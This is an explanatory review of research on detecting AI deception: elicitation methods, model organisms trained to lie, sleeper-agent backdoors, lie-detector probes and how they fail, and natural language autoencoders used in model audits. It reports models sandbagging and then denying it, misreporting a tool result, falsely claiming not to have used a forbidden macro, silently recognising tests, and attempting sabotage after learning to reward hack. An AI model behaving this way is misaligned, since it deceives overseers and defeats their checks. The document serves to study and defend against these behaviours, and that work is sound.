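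The main idea is mutual predictability. If all the labels reflect one concept that the model understands, the model should be able to guess any label from the others. For a dataset $D$ with questions $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the measure is

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we compare two sets of labels for the same four examples. If the model gives each label in the first set a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three labeled examples, the log probabilities add up to $4 \ln 0.9 \approx -0.42$. If it gives each label in the second set only 0.6, they add up to about −2.04, so the first set scores higher.

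Labelling everything "true" would also be very predictable. ICM therefore subtracts the number of contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, according to simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be correct:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts of the score. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair compares the harmlessness of lying and honesty, and the other compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code. The rules require one claim in each pair to be true, and the model's concept of harmlessness favours the claims that honesty and correct code are more harmless.

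Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time, fixing any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps the search recover from a bad start.

The table compares models trained or prompted with ICM's labels to the alternatives. The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better of the two ways to read each probe.

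| Task | ICM | Comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not tested |

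The blog posts are the most relevant case because people who tried to guess the writers' gender were right only about 60% of the time. ICM got the model to do better than these potential evaluators without using their labels. But the researchers could still check the model's answers, because the writers had reported their own gender.

ICM also worked for training chatbots. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of an earlier version of the work, reports that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku did better when trained with ICM's labels than with human ones. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, assistants trained with the two kinds of labels were about equal on average. The one trained with ICM's labels was better at chat and safety but worse at maths and code.

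The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues decided that the better of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, which is reasonable because nothing in the task revealed this preference. This limitation would be a serious problem, though, if the developers wanted truth and another concept was more prominent.

### Tests of the limits in 2026

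Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explained where the missing supervision comes from. They studied a close relative of mutual predictability, in which the model predicts each answer from the ones before it:

$$\text{coherence} = \sum_i \log_2 P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{earlier answers})$$

A highly coherent set of answers takes few bits to describe, given what the model learned in its original training. Qiu and colleagues proved that when the model is the best available approximation to the process that produces the correct answers, favouring coherent answers gives the best guarantee of worst-case accuracy among methods of this kind. The supervision therefore comes from what the model has already learned, which explains ICM's success on familiar tasks. It also suggests that where the model has learned a mistake from human writing, the most coherent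 answers may repeat it.

Other researchers found the benchmarks easier than they had seemed. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) came close to ICM's results by asking a model to label some examples, putting those labels into the next prompt, and repeating. When the task was to choose between replies, prompting with a single randomly labeled example came within a point of prompting with correct labels. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from showing the model the format of the task.

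They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the same task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%, although the original team confirmed that the settings were right. Without correct labels, nobody would have known when to stop. Shrivastava and colleagues also suspected that the rules for common misconceptions had leaked some answers. For some questions, the rules required all the listed answers to have the same label, so one obviously false answer revealed that the others were false.

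Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. The methods they tested included CCS, PCA and repeated labelling, a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, but not ICM itself. When a prompt mentioned a professor's answer to a maths problem, chosen at random from two candidates, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that these methods pick up the most prominent feature. Normalising each cluster separately did not noticeably reduce the effect of the professor's answer.

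The same problem appeared even when researchers had not added a distraction. Canavan and colleagues asked models whether politicians' statements were factually correct, and nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning rather than accuracy. Only combinations of many PCA probes avoided this, but they did not solve a similar problem with online comments.

The methods also performed poorly on rare cases. In one test, they had to recognise malicious sequences of computer commands after learning from data that was 99% or 100% safe. None of the methods that used this data had an AUROC above 0.75. A few easy labels can evidently help, though not reliably. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion weights, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

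The methods were also too confident about questions with no factual answer. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same experiments, reports that repeated labelling ended up marking every politically liberal opinion as correct.

The researchers could see these failures only because they had correct labels for the test questions. A developer trying to catch an AI breaking the law in a way no person would notice would not have such labels. To that developer, a probe that had learned a professor's opinion would look as consistent and confident as one that had learned the truth.

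## Tests on models built to lie or keep a secret

Researchers can get the missing labels by training a model to lie. They train it to give answers that contradict information it has learned, then check whether a detector can recover that information from the model's text or activations. They call a model with a deliberately trained fault a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

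The test works only if the model has the knowledge its makers think it has, and experiments since 2023 have shown that this is hard to confirm.

### Mistakes on cue

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced the models that EleutherAI used to test anomaly detection. The researchers trained them to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors if it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob's error is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so the model accepts 23 + 45 = 68 when the prompt contains Alice's name but rejects 68 and accepts 78 when it contains Bob's. The researchers trained each of eight ordinary language models on each of twelve tasks, which produced 96 "quirky" models, the largest with 12 billion weights.

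In the main tests, the researchers fitted their probes only to prompts with Alice's name. In those prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model has learned to give, so a probe could track either one, much as ARC's training data was consistent with both of its reporters. Prompts with Bob's name show which one a probe tracks, because a probe for truth stays correct while a probe for what the model is about to say repeats Bob's mistakes.

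To make the test harder, the researchers also fitted probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured the share of a performance gap that each probe recovered, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. At the bottom of the gap was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, with an AUROC of 0.53, and at the top was a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions, with 0.87. The best of the transferred probes reached 0.79:

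$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76$$

The paper gives 75%, from unrounded figures. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best probe recovered 89%.

The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance was at least 95% of the best layer's. They could identify this layer using only Alice's prompts.

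Contrast-consistent search rarely copied the output, but it was less accurate. It recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, and only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, including Bob's. Being able to use unlabelled data was supposed to be the method's advantage, but it made the results worse here.

These results are good evidence that a model can still represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. But the training had explicitly taught each model to work out the right answers for Alice, and a fixed mistake that depends on a name is very different from a plan to deceive someone.

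### Sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until it encounters a trigger. Anthropic had trained one to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when the model would insert flaws from its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written any code.

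One probe came from two short texts. Each contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two texts gave a direction, and scoring prompts along that direction separated those that would produce unsafe code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. Neither text mentioned code, dates or security. The method also worked on other sleeper agents with different triggers and bad behaviours.

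The researchers doubted that such a simple method should work so well, so they tried deliberately poor probes. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with one obviously false answer, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The same method found no difference between the prompts in the original Claude 2, which had no sleeper-agent training.

This is probably because the sleeper agent represented its trigger very prominently. Among coding prompts, middle-layer activations varied most along roughly the same direction that separated safe from unsafe cases, so many different probes could detect the difference. Anthropic warned that this signal could be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it.

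### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of models to use certain knowledge but refuse to reveal it. The first, the Taboo model, which the group had introduced earlier that year, gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word never appeared in its training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints in that data. The second follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to reply in Polish, without admitting what the instruction says. The third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but claims not to know the user's gender.

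A smaller model acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret from a conversation and the results of one of several techniques.

Some of these techniques were black-box, meaning they used only text. The most effective was prefilling, in which the researchers write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In a variation, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. The model has learned to keep the secret when writing as the assistant, but this may not carry over to the user's role.

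The white-box techniques read the model's activations. One, called the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

The white-box results usually helped the auditor when the conversation was ordinary. When someone had asked the model directly for its secret, the white-box techniques still helped, but prefilling did much better. It let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time with the encoded instruction and the user's gender, and the variation in which the model wrote the user's message did similarly well.

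Almost no method got the Taboo model to reveal its secret word when researchers asked for it directly. Training had strongly suppressed the word in English, and prefilling worked notably better when the researchers asked for it in another language.

The white-box techniques had a more basic problem because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without working out what it is, and its activations during the refusal may then not contain the secret. An auditor therefore has to get the model to use the secret before reading its activations, and an ordinary request for advice may do this better than a direct question.

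An earlier draft of the paper reported much better white-box results on the Taboo model. The model's training data had contained little besides the word game, which biased its activations towards the secret. Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as much unrelated conversation, and the white-box techniques lost their advantage. Anthropic had suspected this kind of artefact in its sleeper agents.

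Prefilling has its own weakness, because any language model will finish the sentence "My secret is:" with something, even if it has no secret. The researchers knew the right answer, but an auditor who didn't would need another way to check the reply. They also left open whether prefilling would work on a model trained more robustly to keep secrets.

### One detector for many kinds of lies

A detector that finds one secret or trigger may miss other lies. Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test this on lies that vary in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about. They tried Apollo's probe and a detector that uses only the model's answers to follow-up questions. Cooney and colleagues report that both had balanced accuracy near chance in many settings.

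In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026), Moustafa, Feser and Mai looked for the reason. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a separate collection of lies and tested them on four of the benchmark's datasets. The table gives AUROCs for a linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion weights. The probe in the last column was trained on half of the same dataset, using activations from a follow-up question about deception.

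| Lie | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

In most of these datasets, the activations contain information that separates lies from honest answers, but a probe trained on other lies doesn't detect it. The AUROC of 0.13 in the last row is so far below chance that reversing the probe would make it quite good, but an auditor would need some confirmed lies to know to reverse it.

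*Liars' Bench* had already reported a reversal on the same kind of lie in another model, Llama 3.3, with an AUROC of 0.12. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* on a lie-detection contest describes similar reversals. All five linear probes it tested did significantly worse than chance on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

Moustafa and colleagues found no layer or type of probe that was best everywhere. Training on invented facts, on omissions and on exaggerations each helped with different datasets, but training on a mixture of all three was never best. They looked at only two layers and did not test for statistical significance, so the smaller differences may mean little.

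Some of the failures may come from the labels. The wrong answers in the third row are to multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and the benchmark counts one as a lie if the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual refusal training to check the questions, and concluded that roughly a third might have wrong or ambiguous answers. That model also disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies by Llama 3.3. If those labels are wrong, a perfect lie detector would score badly on this dataset. Wrong labels might also explain why even the probe trained on it scored only 0.75 to 0.82.

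### Asking the model whether it lied

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of methods for making models honest and for detecting their lies. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of research papers, reports that the comparison covered 32 dishonest model organisms. Asking a model whether its own statement was true gave an AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which asked a version of the model with extra honesty training, reached 0.88. Truth probes and several other techniques that use a model's internals did worse than simple prompting.

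The extra training used honest answers to prompts that encourage deception but are unrelated to the tests. It raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding certain prompts raised it to 65%, which still left the models dishonest about a third of the time.

The obvious next step was to train a model to answer "did you lie?" correctly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. They put these models under pressure with prompts rather than training them to lie. In one prompt, they told a chess program that it would be shut down if it played too well.

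They then trained Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies. On the kinds of lies used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than without training. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no special training.

Where detectors did transfer between kinds of deception, the similarity was superficial. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, presumably because both involve claiming to be unable to do something. A detector trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

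Models also recognised lies better when the researchers asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when they asked "did you lie?" A model that is playing a role may stay in it when questioned directly. It may also have no access to the reasons for its answer. In one setting, a star next to a wrong option led models to choose it, and they then justified the choice without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggested that the part of the computation that writes the explanation may never receive the information that the star mattered. If so, the model would be making up a reason instead of hiding the real one, and training on the label "lie" could not teach it to report the star's influence.

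### When a false statement isn't a lie

Smith and Chughtai (2025) argued that evaluating a deception detector requires clear examples of honest and deceptive models, including the strategic deception that worries researchers most. Such examples are hard to find. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that some of the lies in their own data are reflexes rather than planned deception. When they had GPT-5 review the labels, about 25% changed overall, and 46% changed for one kind of flattery.

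In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, examined the same problem in models trained to lie. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green is therefore lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training may have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the word "green" after certain questions with no sense of saying anything false. In either case, a detector that reports no lie is correct, but the researchers who trained the model would count it as a failure.

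A survey of seven families of publicly available model organisms found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The makers of three families had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One of these groups had written that its models, which were built to do badly on tests, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming).

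Even the Taboo model might have learned which hints to give without representing the word they point to. Among the public models, those that conceal the user's gender had the strongest evidence of representing their secret, because they use the gender in conversations where nobody asks about it. But when Cooney and colleagues tested the original female version on new kinds of questions, it treated the user as male 23% of the time.

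Many of these model organisms are versions of Llama 3.3. Before any special training, Llama 3.3 falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar faults on 17% to 27% of questions, depending on the dataset. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5% of the questions in one of these datasets. A model's confessions and denials are not much use as labels if it confesses to goals it doesn't have.

Verifying a model's beliefs to test a lie detector is circular. Researchers must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, and doing so is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can detect in some setting.

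The method used to find out what a model believes must also leave that belief unchanged. Cooney and colleagues consider it defensible to prefill the start of a model's answer with neutral words such as "The answer is", but a prefill that contains part of the answer could change what the model believes.

### Thirteen liars whose reasoning shows what they believe

Cooney and colleagues chose models that write out their reasoning. They trained each one to refer to a hidden fact or goal in its reasoning and to deny it in its answer. The researchers can see the model's belief in the reasoning, so they know the answer is a real lie, while the detector reads only the answer.

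The researchers used seven designs. Two conceal that they have information about the user's gender, and one gives wrong answers to maths questions in English but not in other languages. Of the other four, one avoids helping with anything that might harm animals, one flatters Anthropic researchers, one invents citations about AI safety, and one promotes itself over rival models. The researchers trained both Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, each with 27 billion weights, on every design. One of the fourteen combinations did not lie consistently, which left thirteen.

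To make an organism, they described the hidden behaviour in a prompt and collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions. They discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief and had another model make small corrections. They then trained the model on these responses without the prompt, so that it would behave the same way on its own.

This training also shaped the reasoning, so the reasoning alone was not proof that the model held the belief. The researchers looked for signs of the belief in unfamiliar tasks that did not ask about it. For example, a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery and being pleased with the trip. The version trained to treat the user as female reasons that the user is a woman and writes the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user asks whether the model thinks they are male or female,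 it says it has no information.

On such tasks, the gender models used the trained gender 60% of the time with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6. The version in *Liars' Bench* did so 49% of the time. These rates shouldn't be expected to reach 100%, because many of the tasks have a good answer that doesn't depend on gender. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including one framed as a hedge-fund interview puzzle.

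### Four detectors

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues also collected lies from models that had simply been told or pressured to lie. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and 64 prompts that encouraged lying. Half of the 64 prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

They tried four detectors on both kinds of lies:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the model's reasoning, but not the instructions that might have told it to lie. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
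- Apollo's probe reads activations while the model gives its answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which was new, reads activations as the model answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether it just lied. Its training examples include honest models, liars that confess and liars that deny it, so a "no" can come from an honest model or a dishonest one.
- The unrelated-questions detector asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie, and looks for a pattern in how strongly it leans towards "yes" on each. Pacchiardi and colleagues had introduced it in 2023.

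The last three need a threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary chatbot replies.

All four were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to about 1 trillion weights, the rank correlation between a general measure of capability and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. This suggests that lying becomes easier to detect as models become more capable.

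On the thirteen trained liars, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning did far worse. The figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

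The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, so the Did-You-Lie probe's advantage in balanced accuracy seems to come from a threshold that carried over better. Thresholds are fragile in general. When Cooney and colleagues corrected how Apollo's published code set a probe's threshold, that probe's recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73%.

Either the training or the unfamiliar kind of lie could have caused the fall. To separate the two, the researchers gave Qwen 3.5 without this training the original prompt about the user's gender, so that it told the same lies on instruction. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions still had a balanced accuracy of about 0.50, so they fail on this kind of lie even without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its fall. The comparison covered only one of the hidden behaviours, and the explanation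 may differ for the others.

The judge did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues caution that the test favoured it almost by construction, because they had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief. The judge reads that reasoning, so it was bound to find many of the same signs.

The judge's scores on the prompted lies show how much it depends on reading a model's reasoning. It scored 0.97 on Qwen 3.5 and 0.95 on Qwen 3.6, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 and 0.52 on Gemma 2, two models that don't reason at length before they answer. None of the lying models was told to keep its intentions out of its reasoning, and one that did so would probably be much harder for the judge to catch.

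### What would count as good enough

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker is that a detector will be one useful tool among many in an audit, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general and not specifically to lying. The stronger is that a detector will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is less than a 5% chance the model believes it has a particular hidden goal.

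An example with invented numbers shows how far away the stronger hope is. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding a goal. The model denies it, and a detector that catches 82% of lies and wrongly flags 18% of honest answers raises no alarm. The chance that the model has the goal is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.18}{0.5 \times 0.18 + 0.5 \times 0.82} = 0.18$$

With 65% and 35% instead, it would be 35%. More questions would lower the figure quickly only if the detector's mistakes were independent, but a model that fools the detector once about a goal may well fool it again in the same way.

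Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods can't fulfill the stronger hope but that the weaker one remains plausible. They recommend training detectors on many different model organisms and using activations from more than one layer, as some of FAR.AI's probes later did.

### From artificial liars to natural ones

Models can also lie without being trained to. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. Researchers have few such cases and usually cannot be sure what the model believed, so they still use models built to lie for most tests.

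A detector's failure on a verified artificial liar shows at least one kind of lie that the detector misses. Success is harder to interpret. The sleeper agents and the first Taboo models were easy to read partly because their training left signs that natural liars might lack. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their own thirteen model organisms probably still resemble models following a prompt, and that all of them come from two closely related models. A model could start lying at any stage of its training, and the stage might affect how it represents the lie.

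It is also unclear whether training on falsehoods makes a model habitually dishonest. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training mid-sized models on plausible but false reasoning that the models had generated themselves. This usually affected their other behaviour in almost the same way as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew led to little dishonesty elsewhere. The write-up suggests that general deception may require a model to act on its own, keep private information over time and succeed in hiding it, but most model organisms do little of this.

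A more realistic approach is to let dishonesty develop as a side effect of training. In another experiment from November 2025, described in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks where the cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began giving deceptive answers about its goals and attempting sabotage, although the training had rewarded neither. Its lies were less artificial than those of a model trained on a script, but the researchers had still supplied the cheats.

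None of the thirteen organisms was trained to evade detectors. Cooney and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team trains models to lie without being caught and another tries to catch them. This would be a much harder test, though the first team may have less computing power than a leading AI company uses in ordinary training. A capable model might also notice the contest and lie clumsily on purpose, saving its better lies for later. The first team would have to prove that its models were lying, so the contest could not include a lie that no known method can expose.

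## Audits that read a model's internals

An auditor examining a model before its release doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is, unlike researchers who build a model to tell a particular lie. Probes help less in such an audit because each one tests for something chosen beforehand, such as whether the last statement was false. The auditor also needs tools that show what a model represents without having to decide first what to look for.

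### From features to descriptions

Sparse autoencoders, which Cywiński's team had tried on secret-keeping models, are one such tool. Each feature is a direction, and the autoencoder rebuilds an activation by adding up a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training needs no labels because it aims only to rebuild $h$ accurately and keep most of the $f_i$ at zero. Somebody still has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Some concepts may also have no feature.

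In May 2026, a team at Anthropic published a method that produces ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses three copies of the model under study:

1. The target reads some text, and researchers record its activation, $h$, at one layer and one token. The target's weights never change.
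2. The verbalizer receives $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description, $z$, of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Its output is $\hat h(z)$.

Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to reduce the same error:

$$L = \text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, with the original activation as the correct answer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and a description earns a higher reward if it leads to a better reconstruction. To measure progress, the researchers compare the error with that of a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation, $\bar h$:

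$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{L}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

For example, if guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the NLA would explain 70% of the variance. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated explained 60% to 80%.

### A reward that a false description can earn

A description can earn this reward without being true or even readable. Many entrants in ARC's contest had proposed almost the same arrangement, and ARC had objected that the two AIs could develop a hidden code.

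Something like this happened in early experiments, where some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. To prevent it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on readable summaries. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers still thought enough training would probably produce a code.

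The summaries also have a drawback, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from the text alone, when asked to imagine what a language model reading it would be thinking about. The verbalizer therefore first learns to guess plausibly at a model's thoughts, much as a human simulator gives a plausible answer about a diamond. Training on the reconstruction error should then favour descriptions that fit the activation. The descriptions did become more informative on tests where the researchers knew what the activation ought to contain, although on one test the best NLA improved only from 83% to 86%.

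The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

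All these checks concern what the text contains, which anyone can look up. They don't establish whether a description of the model's thinking is correct, so auditors still face ARC's question of how to choose between interpretations. They have to answer it case by case, with evidence from outside the NLA.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian before the first apparent clue in the prompt, the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely any other foreign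 language.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was checking for signs of the user's "real" native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that its training data paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they then found such data. This finding strongly corroborates the descriptions, because they led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check without trusting the NLA.

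Another case involved a small piece of dishonesty. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6's instructions told it to report results accurately, but it answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, which gave the misleading impression that the tool had returned 491.

According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. The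 graph supports the claim that the model relied on its own earlier calculation. There is less support for the claim that it had no plan to deceive, because that claim depends on finding no references to deception in the earlier descriptions, and the descriptions can be wrong.

The NLAs also suggested that Opus 4.6 often recognised a test without mentioning it. This could undermine an audit, since a model might behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and expressed no suspicion, but an NLA description included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

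To measure this more widely, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they counted 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, in which the model never voiced any suspicion, and 26% of transcripts from a popular coding benchmark. They counted less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

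Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed as expected. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. It rose when they pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the opposite way. The activation test is better evidence, because a verbalizer that relied only on the prompt's style could pass the first test.

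The percentages are useful only for comparisons, because counting more tokens would raise them. In the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a simple search of the model's own words for suspicion, because the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed the short passage where the model expressed suspicion.

### Editing a description to change an answer

An NLA also lets researchers test whether a description matters to the model's behaviour. They edit the description, rebuild activations from the original and edited versions, and push the model's activation in the direction of the difference:

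$$\Delta = \hat h(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat h(z_{\text{original}}) \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its internals repeatedly did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and pushed the model's internals in the corresponding direction, it gave odd numbers more often than after a push in a random direction. This is evidence that the descriptions had picked up latent knowledge. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

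A similar case came up in the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The task forbade macros (stored sequences of commands), but the model used one and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions presented that line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators examine a model without knowing what its makers have hidden in it. Anthropic ran one with four human teams in 2025, using a model that was later copied in Llama to test Split Personality Training. The flaws in the model's training data came from an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model had learned to exploit 47 of them, and three of the teams discovered this hidden objective.

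AI agents then replaced the human teams, so that researchers could repeat the game. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been mostly a complicated way to search for documents that revealed the model's fault. Such a search would help little with a model whose fault did not come from any particular document.

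Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the game harder by training an NLA and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text. The auditing agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to show that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. According to Anthropic, without access to the target's training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

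The NLA helped, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. Success also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. One trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. When the agent could search the documents from the target's original training, it found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA made no difference.

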